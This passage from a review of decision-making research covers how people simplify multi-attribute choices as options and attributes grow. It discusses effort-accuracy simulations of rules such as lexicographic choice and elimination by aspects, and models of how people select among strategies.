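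People searched option-wise more often with three candidates than with two, although early experiments had led researchers to expect more attribute-wise search with more options. Search was mostly option-wise in about a third of choices with two candidates and about 42 percent with three, according to Böckenholt and Hynan's corrected measure, which allows for the shape of the table. The Duke researchers suggested that the running totals needed for attribute-wise search are harder to keep for three candidates than for two. Adding attributes had no consistent effect on the order of search.

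The estimated effects of the attributes stayed fairly stable as the table grew, which is useful to survey researchers who want to know what voters care about but is weak evidence that people weighed every attribute. A voter who decides by gun control alone will show the same effect of gun control whether the table has five attributes or eleven. The participants were also unusually alike, since 86 percent were Democrats or leaned that way. Three policy positions dominated both their choices and their attention, so the other attributes were unlikely to change a choice, whether or not people read them. An earlier experiment on apartments gives another reason for caution. The researchers expected a statistical model that assumes trade-offs to predict choices less accurately as people switched to other rules in larger sets, but they did not find this loss of accuracy.

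The older pattern returns with larger numbers of options. Stanley and Wedell (2024), in *Impact of choice set complexity on decoy effects*, had people shop for groceries from sets of 3, 9 or 15 products and recorded their eye movements. As the sets grew, people made more attribute-wise comparisons, read a smaller share of the information and more often made choices that fitted the lexicographic rule. The increase in attribute-wise comparisons is the least convincing by itself, because the number of options alone can produce it. In a table with four attributes, for example, completely random looking would lower the search index from +.20 with 3 options to −.65 with 15. The lexicographic choices are better evidence, because the shape of the table can't produce them.

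That experiment was mainly designed to study decoys, options that make another option look better. One kind of decoy is clearly worse than one product but not clearly worse than its rival, which draws people to the first product. This effect shrank as the number of products rose, and it was stronger when the products were sorted by their attribute values than when they were in random order. To be swayed by a decoy, a shopper presumably has to notice how it compares with the product next to it, so the weaker effect with more products fits the idea that shoppers no longer made many of these comparisons.

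More options can also cause people to skip attributes. Researchers who model consumer choice use the term "attribute non-attendance" for leaving an attribute unread or giving it no weight. Grebitus and Roosen (2018), in *Influence of non-attendance on choices with varying complexity*, tracked the eyes of 109 people in one experiment and 117 in another while they chose among products. People ignored single attributes and sometimes entire products, and they ignored more attributes when there were more products. Grebitus and Roosen therefore recommended that such surveys show two products at a time instead of four.

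Attribute non-attendance is often hard to interpret, because it can be unclear whether a person skipped an attribute because the table was too large or because they didn't care about it. Someone who doesn't care where a product comes from loses nothing by not reading its origin. But that indifference shouldn't depend on how many products are on the screen. If people skip more attributes with four products than with two, at least some of the skipping is probably a reaction to the size of the task.

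People may also carry habits over from one table to the next. *Surprising adaptivity to set size changes in multi-attribute repeated choice tasks* (Meißner, Oppewal and Huber, 2020) tracked people's eyes across eight choices in which the number of options rose, fell or stayed the same. People adjusted quickly and almost completely, both in how much they read and in how they narrowed down the options, whereas earlier work had described them as slow to change how they searched. But people who had been searching attribute-wise tended to keep doing so as the sets grew. An experiment that starts everyone on small sets could therefore find more attribute-wise search in large sets than it would if people saw the large sets first. The Duke experiment avoided this by randomizing the order.

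### Why the answers differ

Part of the disagreement comes from what researchers mean by a change of strategy. Suppose the manager with four plans reads only effectiveness and cost, the two most important attributes, and weighs them properly:

- Plan C gets .30 × 8 + .25 × 6 = 3.90
- Plan B gets .30 × 7 + .25 × 7 = 3.85
- Plan D gets .30 × 5 + .25 × 9 = 3.75
- Plan A gets .30 × 9 + .25 × 4 = 3.70

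The manager picks C, which ranks third of the four plans when all five attributes count. The manager reads two cells for each plan, cost and effectiveness, and a good score on cost can make up for a poor one on effectiveness, so a researcher would probably call the strategy compensatory. But safety margin, reversibility and speed have no influence on the choice.

Olshavsky's finding that people kept their rule but became more selective could describe this behavior. People went on trading good points against bad, but only among the attributes they still read, so the early result didn't mean that they cope well with extra attributes. For someone who wants to know whether every attribute counted, selective reading is as serious a departure from full weighing as a switch to elimination.

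It also matters whether people are inferring a value or choosing what they prefer. With the diamonds, people were inferring a value, and the weights on the screen gave every attribute some importance, so anyone who ignored the certifying laboratory left out relevant evidence. With apartments and candidates, people use their own weights, some of which may be zero. A voter who doesn't care about a candidate's religion can skip that row and still follow the weighted additive rule. Because people can skip attributes in this way, experiments on preferences may make extra attributes look less demanding than they are.

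Hidden information is another part of the explanation. Glöckner and Betsch's experiment with hidden and visible cells suggests that the effort of getting information matters, as does an experiment by Arndt Bröder and Stefanie Schiffer that Pachur describes. When people had to recall the attributes from memory, 44 percent used take-the-best, compared with 20 percent when the attributes were on the screen. By hiding information, the boards in the early apartment experiments may also have exaggerated how readily people eliminate options. But the boards can't have produced the whole effect, because Stanley and Wedell's eye-tracked shoppers also moved toward the lexicographic rule as the number of products rose.

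Differences in the number of options explain much of the remaining disagreement. Adding a third candidate made people search somewhat more option-wise, while fifteen groceries made them search more attribute-wise. These results can both be right, because with three options it is still practical to form an overall impression of each one and pick the best. With fifteen, people would have to form and remember fifteen impressions, so comparing the options on a single attribute such as price becomes much more attractive. No single experiment here covers the whole range from two options to fifteen with a measure that corrects for the shape of the table, so we can only guess where the direction reverses.

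### At what sizes people simplify

The evidence is stronger that adding options, rather than attributes, makes people drop options without weighing them. The effect appears with apartments, gambles and groceries, and with both hidden and visible information. The loan officers' behavior also fits, although their tasks don't isolate the number of options. With two options and about four attributes, most people seem to use a compensatory strategy. With three or four options, they leave more of the table unread but show little sign of eliminating options systematically. Six options may be an intermediate case, since Russo and Rosen's car buyers compared pairs and did not eliminate in sequence. With nine to fifteen options, basing the choice on one attribute is noticeably more common.

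These sizes are where particular experiments observed each behavior, not thresholds. They could change with the similarity of the options, the effort of looking up information and the chooser's motivation. The loan officers became more compensatory when the companies resembled each other, and the diamond pickers in Berlin mostly kept adding up eight attributes, while those in Basel often didn't.

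The strongest evidence on attributes is that people read them selectively. The Duke participants left more than a quarter of the cells unseen with two candidates and five attributes, and more than half with three candidates and eleven attributes. The evidence that extra attributes also change the rule people use to decide comes mainly from Pachur's comparison of four and eight attributes, and the share of people who changed differed greatly between the two experiments. Under similar conditions, roughly a tenth to a half of people will probably decide on a single attribute when they compare two options on eight visible attributes. Many of the others will take much longer and make more mistakes, even with only two options.

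## How much accuracy do simple rules give up, and how much effort do they save?

Someone who compares two diamonds on one attribute finishes sooner than someone who adds up all eight attributes, and may often pick the same diamond. Whether the shortcut is a mistake depends on how much worse it makes the choices and how much work it saves. Researchers can't easily measure either in experiments, because they rarely know for certain which rule a person followed. In the 1980s Eric Johnson, John Payne and James Bettman got around this by programming a computer to follow each rule exactly on thousands of invented choices. They recorded how good the choices were and how much work each one took.

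### Counting the steps

Johnson and Payne (1984), in *Effort and Accuracy in Choice*, described each rule as a sequence of small mental steps called elementary information processes. These are reading a value, moving to the next one, comparing two values, finding the difference between them, adding, multiplying a value by a weight, eliminating an option and announcing the choice. They measured a rule's effort by the number of steps it takes to reach a choice.

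The scheme used in *A Componential Analysis of Cognitive Effort in Choice* (Bettman, Johnson and Payne, 1988) leaves out moves, because every read involves one. By this scheme, the weighted additive rule takes 79 steps for the four plans. For each of the twenty cells, the manager reads the weight, reads the score and multiplies them, which makes 40 reads and 20 multiplications. Totaling the products takes 16 additions, and keeping track of the best plan so far takes 3 comparisons.

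Elimination by aspects with a cutoff of 6 takes 47 steps, although the manager reads only nine scores. The manager also reads weights 12 times to find the next most important attribute, looks up three cutoffs, makes 18 comparisons, and discards three plans and two used attributes. So the manager skips 55 percent of the table but saves only 40 percent of the steps. The lexicographic rule takes far fewer steps, with nine reads and seven comparisons.

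The lexicographic rule saves a larger share of the work as the number of options and attributes grows. In the simulations by Payne and colleagues, which also count moves as steps, the weighted additive rule takes an average of 28 steps with two options and two attributes, while the lexicographic rule takes 21.3, a saving of about a quarter. With eight options and eight attributes, the averages are 400 and 172.5, a saving of more than half.

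### Scoring the choices

Relative accuracy measures how far a rule's choice improves on a random pick, as a share of the improvement that the weighted additive rule achieves:

relative accuracy = (weighted total of the rule's choice − average total) / (highest total − average total)

The average total is the baseline because it is what random picks yield in the long run. For the four plans, the average is 6.50 and the highest total is D's 7.60. Elimination by aspects picks B, which scores (7.25 − 6.50) / (7.60 − 6.50) = .68. The lexicographic rule picks A, which scores (5.10 − 6.50) / (7.60 − 6.50) = −1.27, much worse than choosing at random in this table. The equal-weight rule picks D, which scores 1.

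The published scores are averages over many tables, so a rule that averages .90 can still do as badly in one table as the lexicographic rule does here.

The measure also gives partial credit for choices that are close to the best. Johnson and Payne simulated rules for choosing among gambles, including one that uses only each gamble's most likely outcome. With eight gambles and uneven probabilities, that rule found the best gamble only 62 percent of the time. But its relative accuracy was .93, because the gambles it picked instead were usually almost as good.

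### No rule does well everywhere

Payne and colleagues tested ten rules, including the weighted additive rule and random choice, on tables with 2, 5 or 8 options and 2, 5 or 8 attributes. The scores were random numbers from 0 to 1,000. Some tables had fairly even weights, such as .22, .26, .24 and .28, and others had uneven ones, such as .03, .02, .09 and .86. Some tables excluded dominated options, meaning any option for which another was at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. Four levels of time pressure and two settings of the cutoff brought the total to 288 conditions, and each rule made 200 choices in each.

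The table below gives relative accuracy without time pressure, averaged over choice problems of different sizes. Differences of less than about .03 could be due to chance.

| Rule | Even weights, dominated options possible | Uneven weights, dominated options possible | Even weights, none dominated | Uneven weights, none dominated | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted additive | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 160 |
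| Equal-weight | .89 | .67 | .41 | .27 | 85 |
| Lexicographic | .69 | .90 | .67 | .90 | 60 |
| Lexicographic semiorder | .71 | .87 | .64 | .77 | 78–81 |
| Elimination by aspects | .67 | .66 | .54 | .56 | 82–88 |
| Majority | .62 | .48 | .07 | .09 | 140–148 |
| Satisficing | .32 | .31 | .03 | .07 | 49–61 |
| Elimination, then weighted additive | .84 | .79 | .69 | .66 | 102–106 |
| Elimination, then majority | .69 | .59 | .29 | .31 | 86–89 |

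Under the majority rule, a person compares two options, keeps the one that is better on more attributes, and then compares it with the next option.

Some simple rules give up little accuracy in the right conditions. When the weights are uneven, the lexicographic rule gets 90 percent of the possible improvement for less than 40 percent of the work. If one attribute has a weight of .86, the option that is best on it is usually the best overall. When the weights are even and the choices may include dominated options, the equal-weight rule gets 89 percent for about half the work. But each rule does much worse in other conditions, so a person who wants to choose well with little effort has to know several rules and when to use them.

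Elimination by aspects achieves between 54 and 67 percent of the possible improvement with about half the work of full weighing. The lexicographic rule matches or beats it in every column and takes fewer steps. One likely reason is that elimination by aspects treats all scores that pass a cutoff as equally good, so with a cutoff of 500 it doesn't distinguish 510 from 990.

Johnson and Payne's simulations also show how accuracy changes with the number of options and attributes. They used 2, 4 or 8 gambles with 2, 4 or 8 outcomes, which correspond to attributes. When probabilities were fairly even and dominated gambles were possible, the rule that looks only at the most likely outcome scored .75 with two gambles and .72 with eight, but its score fell from .88 with two outcomes to .57 with eight. When probabilities were uneven, going from two to eight outcomes lowered the score only from .91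 to .87. So deciding on a single attribute loses more accuracy as attributes are added, unless one of them matters far more than the rest.

### Eliminating first and then weighing

One combined rule in the table eliminates by aspects until three or fewer options remain, then applies the weighted additive rule to those. It scores between .66 and .84 and takes about 65 percent of the steps of full weighing. Only the lexicographic rule and the lexicographic semiorder do about as well across the four conditions. Both take fewer steps but do worse than the combined rule when weights are even and dominated options are possible.

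The combined rule is most attractive when there are many options. Johnson and Payne tried a version that weighed the last three gambles only on the outcomes it had not yet examined. When the number of gambles increased from two to eight, this version went from 39.3 to 59.7 steps, while adding up all the payoffs and ignoring their probabilities went from 43.3 to 173.3 steps.

Careful weighing at the end can't recover a good plan that was eliminated earlier. With a cutoff of 6, elimination drops plan D, the best plan, on effectiveness and leaves A, B and C. Weighing these three carefully leads to B, which elimination alone would also have picked. The second step also has to be a good one, since finishing with the majority rule gives lower scores than elimination by aspects alone in three of the four conditions.

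### When only good options are left

Most of the simple rules become much less accurate when dominated options are removed. The majority rule's accuracy falls from .62 to .07 with even weights, and satisficing's from .32 to .03. Johnson and Payne concluded that some rules had looked accurate only because they avoided clearly inferior options. A cruder elimination rule they simulated, which ignores probabilities, found the best of eight nondominated gambles 12 or 13 percent of the time, no better than guessing.

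If no option is dominated, an option that beats another on one attribute must lose to it on some other attribute, so strengths and weaknesses tend to cancel out. With two options and two attributes, for example, each option wins once under the majority rule, and the simulated rule breaks the tie by whichever attribute comes last, regardless of which option is better. The equal-weight rule loses accuracy because the options' unweighted totals move closer together, so the best choice depends more on the weights, which the rule ignores. The lexicographic rule loses little accuracy because it chooses by the attribute with the largest weight.

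A person choosing from a shortlist is in this position, whether a colleague or an AI system prepared it. The four plans are an example, since none of them is dominated. If the shortlist already leaves out the obviously bad plans, a quick rule that used to work well may be close to useless. The person can't easily notice this, because every plan on the list looks reasonable.

The loss behind a given relative accuracy score depends on how different the remaining options are, because the score is divided by the gap between the best option and the average one. If all the plans on a shortlist have almost the same weighted total, a score of .07 means a tiny loss. If their totals range from 5.10 to 7.60, as in the example, the same score means giving up nearly all of a substantial improvement over the average plan.

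### Running out of time

Payne and colleagues represented time pressure by stopping each rule after 150, 100 or 50 steps. For rules that keep track of the best option so far, such as the weighted additive rule, they then selected that option. For elimination by aspects and the lexicographic rule, they selected at random from the options not yet eliminated.

The weighted additive rule still scored at least .90 with 150 steps and between .77 and .82 with 100. With 50 steps it collapsed:

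| Relative accuracy with 50 steps | Even weights, dominated options possible | Uneven weights, dominated options possible | Even weights, none dominated | Uneven weights, none dominated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted additive | .28 | .28 | .12 | .24 |
| Equal-weight | .72 | .55 | .26 | .18 |
| Lexicographic | .47 | .59 | .48 | .60 |
| Elimination by aspects | .49 | .65 | .48 | .61 |
| Elimination, then weighted additive | .43 | .48 | .27 | .43 |

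In the largest tables, the weighted additive rule takes about 50 steps for each option. A chooser who has to stop after the first option has scored it but knows nothing about the other seven, so picking it is no better than guessing. Elimination by aspects and the lexicographic rule start by checking many options on the most important attribute, so a chooser who has to stop early has usually ruled out some bad ones.

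The combined rule does worse than elimination alone under this limit. With two options, it skips elimination and starts weighing immediately. With five or eight, it may run out of steps before it finishes weighing. Elimination by aspects unexpectedly scores slightly higher on average with 150 steps (.69) than with no limit (.61). Payne and colleagues don't explain this difference, so the rule's small losses under time pressure should be treated as approximate.

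### Do people adjust as the simulations predict?

If people use rules that suit the conditions, they should do more of their search attribute by attribute when weights are uneven and when they have very little time. Payne and colleagues tested this with 16 Duke University students, who each used Mouselab to make 40 choices among four gambles. Each gamble had four possible outcomes, whose probabilities served as the weights. The students could win up to $9.99. They had 15 seconds for each of half the choices, while students in pilot tests took about 50 seconds when they had no limit.

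| | Even probabilities, no limit | Uneven probabilities, no limit | Even probabilities, 15 seconds | Uneven probabilities, 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks per choice | 41 | 31 | 18 | 16 |
| Time on the most likely outcome | 33% | 42% | 35% | 46% |
| Search index | −.11 | −.32 | −.13 | −.43 |
| Relative accuracy, first half | .69 | .59 | .27 | .40 |
| Relative accuracy, second half | .61 | .61 | .62 | .64 |

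When the probabilities were uneven, the students searched more attribute-wise and spent more of their time on the most likely outcome. The shape of the table can't explain this, since it was the same throughout. Random clicking would have given an index of about −.14, so with even probabilities the search was not particularly attribute-wise. In the simulations, uneven weights barely changed the effort the rules took but did change their accuracy, so the students' response suggests that people care about choosing well and don't simply look for the least work.

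The evidence that time pressure changes strategy is weaker. The students looked at fewer cells and spent less time on each, about half a second instead of two thirds of a second. But the search index moved only from −.22 to −.28 on average, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The simulations also predict that attribute-wise search leads to better choices when time is short and the probabilities are uneven. In the second half of the experiment, students who searched more option-wise chose better in the other three conditions, with correlations between .30 and .41. When time was short and the probabilities were uneven, they tended to choose worse, as predicted, but that correlation (−.20) was not statistically significant either.

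The time limit roughly halved relative accuracy in the first half of the experiment, but with practice it had no visible effect on accuracy in the second. In a second experiment, ten students had 25 seconds. They again searched more by attribute when the probabilities were uneven, and the limit made them work faster but didn't change their search pattern. Payne and colleagues proposed that people under time pressure first work faster, then read more selectively, and change their rule only as a last resort. This fits the two experiments, but they involved different people and only 26 in all.

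The students' relative accuracy was about .6, well below the .9 that the best simple rule reached under similar conditions. Part of the gap may reflect the students' preferences, because the score treats the gamble with the highest average payoff as correct, even though a student who prefers a safer gamble isn't making a mistake.

### How far the results depend on the assumptions

The effort figures give every step the same weight, although multiplying is harder than reading. Johnson and Payne checked whether this mattered by weighting the steps with times from earlier research on mental arithmetic and similar tasks. The weighted and unweighted figures correlated at .97.

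Bettman and colleagues then timed the steps directly. They trained seven adults to use six rules and had them choose among fictional job candidates, 20 times with each rule. Cells opened only in the order the rule required, so the researchers knew which steps each person was supposed to take. Reading a value took an estimated 1.19 seconds, including the mouse movement, while a multiplication took 2.23 seconds and an addition 0.84 seconds. The estimates for comparisons (0.09 seconds) and eliminations (1.80 seconds) are less reliable, because rules that need many of one also need many of the other.

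A simple count of steps explained 75 percent of the variation in how long choices took. Giving each kind of step its own time raised this to 84 percent, and letting those times differ between people raised it to 90 percent. Each kind of step took about the same time whichever rule it belonged to. However, time is an imperfect measure of effort, since it had a correlation of only .29 with people's ratings of how hard each choice felt.

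The shortcuts save more effort when it is measured by estimated time rather than by number of steps. For the four plans, the steps would take an estimated 106 seconds or so for full weighing and about 39 seconds for elimination by aspects. Elimination therefore takes 37 percent as long as full weighing, although it uses 59 percent as many steps. These figures are a slight extrapolation because the experiment stopped at four attributes. People in pilot tests had found more than four extremely difficult, particularly with the weighted additive rule.

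The simulations also apply every rule without error, whereas the seven trained adults picked the wrong candidate in 11.4 percent of their choices. The weighted additive rule and elimination by aspects together accounted for more than half of the errors. *Cognitive Effort and Decision Making Strategies* (Bettman, Johnson and Payne, 1986), an earlier version of the study, found that the number of steps didn't fully explain the errors and that the size of the table also mattered. This is probably because people have to keep track of things such as which options they have eliminated. A person who tries to weigh everything in a large table will therefore fall short of the score of 1.00 that the weighted additive rule gets by definition.

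Another assumption is that the chooser knows the weights. In practice a manager has to come up with them and may get them wrong. The equal-weight rule, which ignores weights, gives an idea of how much wrong weights could reduce accuracy. It loses 11 percent of the possible improvement in the most favorable condition and 73 percent in the least favorable.

Payne and colleagues also gave the shortcuts favorable settings. They tried several cutoff values and kept the most efficient, and their version of elimination by aspects always started with the most important attribute. The cruder version that Johnson and Payne simulated ignored importance and scored only about .28 on average, compared with .61 for the version that used it. The two simulations differed in other ways, but Payne and colleagues considered the order of search a main reason for the gap. Their scores therefore probably overstate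 how accurate elimination by aspects would be for someone who starts with whatever attribute stands out.

Payne and colleagues also simplified the choices by drawing each score independently, apart from removing dominated options, so a high score on one attribute did not predict high scores on the others. Real attributes are often related. If plans that are good on one attribute tend to be good on the rest, ignoring most attributes loses little accuracy. But if effective plans tend to be hard to reverse, a reviewer who chooses by effectiveness alone will tend to pick plans that are hard to reverse.

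The results also depend on using the weighted additive rule as the standard. Johnson and Payne repeated their analysis with a scale on which each extra dollar counts for a little less than the one before, and the pattern was similar. But that standard still lets a high score on one attribute make up for a low score on another. For a manager with a firm minimum on safety, the conjunctive rule may be the better standard, and the weighted additive rule could then lead to mistakes.

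## Do people really switch strategies?

The simulations show which rule suits which table, but not how a person would find this out, or whether people have separate rules to choose from at all. A manager who weighs two plans carefully but drops most of a dozen after a glance may have changed methods, or used one method throughout and stopped earlier. Psychologists have argued about this since the 1970s. The answer affects what would get people to simplify less.

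### Choosing a strategy by its costs and benefits

In 1978 Lee Roy Beach and Terence Mitchell proposed that people choose a strategy much as they choose anything else. In their model, each strategy has some chance of leading to a good choice and takes some effort. The person subtracts the effort from the expected benefit and uses the strategy with the largest difference. Payne, Bettman and Johnson built on this idea, using their step counts to measure effort.

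Comparing strategies by their effort and accuracy also takes effort. To know how much accuracy elimination by aspects would lose on the four plans, the manager would have to compute the weighted totals, and would then have no reason to eliminate anything. Rieskamp (2008), in *The importance of learning when making inferences*, points out that the person would also need a strategy for comparing the strategies, and then a way to select that strategy, and this can go on forever. A rough estimate would avoid the regress, but then the theory has to explain where the estimate comes from.

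People also don't behave as if they had done the calculation in advance. Rieskamp reanalyzed an experiment by Newell, Weston and Shanks in which 24 people repeatedly picked the better of two company shares. They paid 1 penny to see each of six attributes and earned 7 pence for a correct choice. Someone who bought all six could earn at most 1 penny per choice, while guessing earned 3.5 pence on average. Anyone who had weighed the costs and benefits would have bought very little from the start. But 14 of the 24 seem to have begun with a preference for adding up the attributes. By the last third of the experiment, 11 people probably used take-the-best and 9 probably used a rule that weighed the evidence.

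### Learning what works

Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto proposed in 2006 that people learn which strategy to use from its past success. In their model, called strategy selection learning, each strategy i has a score qᵢ, and the probability of using it is its share of the total:

P(strategy i) = qᵢ / Σⱼ qⱼ

Each choice adds its payoff to the score of the strategy that the person used. With the average estimates from the share experiment, the weighted additive rule starts at about 74 pence and take-the-best at about 52, so a person has a 41 percent chance of using take-the-best at first. If we ignore the cost of information, ten correct choices with take-the-best add 70 pence to its score and raise that chance to 62 percent.

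Rieskamp and Otto tested the model on people who made 168 investment choices with feedback. Take-the-best earned the most for one group and the weighted additive rule for the other, and each group gradually moved toward its more profitable rule. Bröder and Newell (2008), in *Challenging some common beliefs*, found the same tendency across 11 experimental conditions. People used take-the-best more when its payoff was higher relative to full weighing, with a correlation of .83. But when the payoffs changed partway through an experiment, most people kept using their usual rule, and a hint about the change hardly helped.

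A single score per strategy can't tell a person to use one rule for this table and another for the next. Lieder and Griffiths (2017), in *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning*, therefore proposed that people learn to predict how well each strategy will do on a particular problem. They make the prediction from features they can see quickly, such as the number of options or how uneven the weights are, and choose the strategy with the highest

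predicted value = expected payoff − γ × expected time

where γ is what the person could otherwise earn in a unit of time. Both expectations come from simple formulas that the person adjusts with experience, so applying them takes almost no effort and the regress stops. The model also makes people occasionally try a strategy they are unsure about.

Lieder and Griffiths ran four experiments:

- In the first, 100 people learned two methods of sorting numbers. One was faster for short or nearly sorted lists and the other for long lists in nearly reverse order. The first was faster on most of the practice lists, so people who had learned only which was better on average would always have chosen it. Instead, 83 percent matched the method to the list.
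- In the second, thinking about gambles took more time than it was worth. People went from inspecting 37 percent of the problems to inspecting 19 percent, and earned more points per second.
- In the third, thinking became worthwhile partway through. People went from opening 5.0 boxes per worthwhile problem to opening 6.4.
- In the fourth, 100 people each made 100 choices between two companies that wanted a loan. Take-the-best and the weighted additive rule disagreed every time, and each was right half the time. People agreed with the right rule in 76 percent of choices, rising from 70 percent in the first ten to 80 percent in the last ten.

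The second and third experiments show that people learn how much to think, which they could do without separate strategies. The fourth looks like better evidence of switching, but Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge that one strategy might have worked on both kinds of problem.

One such strategy is to subtract .50 from each weight in Rieskamp and Otto's weighted additive rule. Their rule used each attribute's accuracy as its weight, but an attribute that is right 50 percent of the time is no better than a guess. With the adjusted weights, if an attribute with 90 percent accuracy favors company A and three with 63, 60 and 57 percent favor B, A wins by .40 to .30, which agrees with take-the-best. If an attribute with 95 percent accuracy favors A and two with 93 and 90 percent favor B, B wins by .83 to .45, which agrees with the weighted additive rule. Both answers were correct in the experiment,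 so a person could reach them without switching strategies. The older model with one score per strategy also fits Rieskamp and Otto's data better than the newer one.

### One process that stops early

In evidence-accumulation models, a person collects evidence until one option is far enough ahead, then stops. Changing only the required lead can make this one process produce the choices of different strategies. Suppose the manager compares plans B and D one attribute at a time, starting with the most important. Effectiveness puts B ahead by .60 weighted points. If the manager stops at a lead of .50, B wins after one attribute, as under the lexicographic rule. If the manager requires a lead of .70, neither plan reaches it, so the manager reads all five attributes and chooses D, which finishes .35 ahead, as under the weighted additive rule.

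Someone using take-the-best stops searching at the first attribute that separates the options, however weak it is, while someone using a threshold keeps searching if the evidence is weak. *Toolbox or adjustable spanner* (2016) tested this difference in three experiments, using boards that showed some of the information and hid the rest. Most people stopped as a threshold predicts.

The result was different when people could see all the information. In the two experiments in *Empirical comparison of the adjustable spanner and the adaptive toolbox models of choice* (2019), a model with separate strategies predicted choices better than one with a single adjustable process. Simulations in the same paper showed that the two models rarely predict different choices, which helps explain why the debate has lasted so long.

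Dubey, Sarkar and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *A Minimal Model of Bounded Trade-Off Screening in Multi-Attribute Choice*, suggest another adjustable process, in which people reject an option if its losses are too large compared with its gains. How much imbalance people tolerate depends on the situation. The researchers have so far tested the idea only in simulations.

### One process that uses everything in view

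In *Multiple-reason decision making based on automatic processing*, Glöckner and Betsch argue from their experiments with hidden and visible cells that combining attributes takes little effort and looking them up is the hard part.

Their model is a network with a node for each attribute and each option. Each attribute strengthens the options it favors and weakens those it counts against. The options also affect the attributes in turn, so evidence for the leading option becomes stronger and evidence against it weaker. The network updates these strengths repeatedly until they settle, and the person chooses the strongest option. Much of this happens automatically.

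The network's choices can also look like those of take-the-best. For two options, the weight of an attribute with accuracy v is (v − .50)ᴾ, where P measures how sensitive the person is to differences in accuracy. Suppose an expert who is right 80 percent of the time favors share A, and two who are right 70 and 65 percent of the time favor B. With P = 1, B has the greater total weight, .35 to .30. With P = 2, A does, .09 to about .06. The person considers all three experts in both cases, but with the higher P the best expert outweighs the other two.

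Decision times can help test this. If people work through attributes one at a time, they should take longer when there are more attributes. In the network, decision time depends on how well the attributes agree. *Contrasting holistic-compensatory with probabilistic heuristic strategies in multi-attribute decisions* describes an experiment by Glöckner and Betsch in which an extra attribute could speed up choices when it made the evidence more consistent.

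In *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, Forst and Glöckner (2026) had 128 people each make 60 choices between two shares, using visible predictions from four experts. They told some people to decide quickly and intuitively and others to take their time and reflect. The reflective group took longer per choice (9.2 seconds versus 5.6) and chose correctly more often (91 percent versus 87), but the mix of strategies was about the same in both groups. Overall, the network best described 59 percent of people, the weighted additive rule 28 percent, and simpler rules 13 percent.

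This classification depends heavily on decision times and confidence ratings, because choices alone do little to distinguish the two models. Take-the-best alone matched 87 percent of all choices, and the best version of the network matched 93 percent. There were always four experts, but people decided faster when one share was clearly better, which supports the network. The experiment used a small table, so it can't show what happens in a large one.

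In *Fast Weighted Compensatory Information Integration Also in Highly Complex Decisions that Include Biasing Factors*, Lisovoj and Glöckner collected 55,640 choices from 212 people who saw 6 or 12 attributes. With both numbers of attributes, compensatory strategies best described more than 70 percent of people, and the network predicted their behavior best. This fits Pachur's results in Berlin better than those in Basel. But even in Berlin, people who weighed everything slowed down sharply when there were more attributes, so combining them took effort.

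Nearly all of these tests used two options, but the best evidence that people switch strategies comes from choices among many. A network that uses all the information shown can't explain why people leave so much of it unread.

### Hard comparisons

Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, explain some odd choices without assuming that anyone switches rules or ignores attributes. In their model, people get only a noisy impression of which of two options is better, and large tradeoffs make the impression noisier. The ease of a comparison depends on the ratio

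|difference in weighted totals| / sum of the weighted differences on each attribute

The ratio is 1 when one option is at least as good as the other on every attribute, and it falls as advantages and disadvantages cancel out. For plans B and D, the totals differ by .35 and the absolute differences on the five attributes add up to 1.55, so the ratio is .23. It is .64 for B and A, and .51 for D and A.

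With two options, the noise causes mistakes but doesn't favor the worse option, as it can when there are more. The manager can see fairly easily that B is better than A, but less easily that D is better than A. If B and D are too hard to compare directly, including A can therefore push the manager toward B, even though D has the higher total.

In Shubatt and Yang's experiments with two options, people were about 15 percentage points more likely to change their choice on a repeated problem when the tradeoffs were hardest than when they were easiest. Their model leaves out how people search for information, so it can't explain why people leave some cells unread. It could be true alongside any of the other accounts.

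### What to expect in larger tables

| Account | As the table grows | What should reduce simplifying |
|---|---|---|
| Costs and benefits | People simplify more, because full weighing costs more | Higher stakes or easier reading |
| One learned score per strategy | People keep using whatever has worked before | Feedback that rewards full weighing |
| Learned predictions for each problem | People adjust at once if they have learned how size matters | Feedback on tables of different sizes |
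| Evidence accumulation | People still stop early if the first attributes give a clear lead | A higher threshold |
| Network | People use all visible attributes but take longer when these conflict | Showing everything at once |
| Comparison complexity | People choose less consistently if the tradeoffs get harder | Smaller tradeoffs between options |

In the eye-tracking evidence, people adjust almost completely when the number of options changes. This counts against the account in which each strategy has a single score, although people's habit of searching by attribute fits it. Under both learning accounts, experience may also teach anyone who reviews plans to read less, even when this leads to worse choices. The manager rarely finds out how a rejected plan would have turned out, but always notices the time saved by reading less.

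Ignoring most options may be sensible when there are many. *Optimal allocation of finite sampling capacity in accumulator models of multi-alternative decision making* (Ramírez-Ruiz and Moreno-Bote, 2021) calculates how to divide a fixed amount of time among many options when each look gives only noisy information. Looking at too many options reveals little about each, while looking at only one leaves nothing to compare it with. When information is very scarce, the best policy is to look at five options and ignore the rest. The calculation assumes that the options look alike beforehand and that the chooser divides the time in advance, so five isn't a general limit for reviewers.

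Some practical advice holds whichever account is right. Showing all the values together is a sensible default, because it makes reading easier and none of the accounts gives a reason to hide them. A low-weight attribute such as reversibility can easily have no effect on the choice, because the manager may never read it, stop before reaching it, give it almost no weight or be unable to judge the tradeoff. If a plan must be reversible, checking that separately is safer than relying on one column in a large table.

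## How many attributes can a person combine at once?

A person can weigh a plan on ten attributes by adding them up one at a time. The often-quoted limit of about seven things, or more recently about four, applies to how much people can remember or take in at once, so it doesn't rule this out. The number of attributes matters much more when they interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the values of the others.

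### Remembering, counting and relating

Working memory is the small amount of information a person can keep in mind for a short time. *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) made its limit famous by pointing out that people can repeat a list of about seven digits or words. *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (Cowan, 2001) put the limit at about four, based on experiments in which people couldn't rehearse the items or combine them into larger units.

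Psychologists call these units chunks. Cowan (2015), in *George Miller's magical number of immediate memory in retrospect*, gives the example of the letters FBICIAUSA. Someone who recognizes FBI, CIA and USA has three chunks to remember instead of nine letters. Telephone numbers usually have six to ten digits, but people divide them into groups of two to four.

Subitizing is seeing how many objects there are without counting them. Miller thought people could do this with six or seven objects, but later research found a limit of three or four. For larger numbers, people count or recognize a pattern, such as the six dots on a die. A manager can see at a glance that a plan has three plus signs in its row, but knowing the number doesn't help if the pluses differ in importance.

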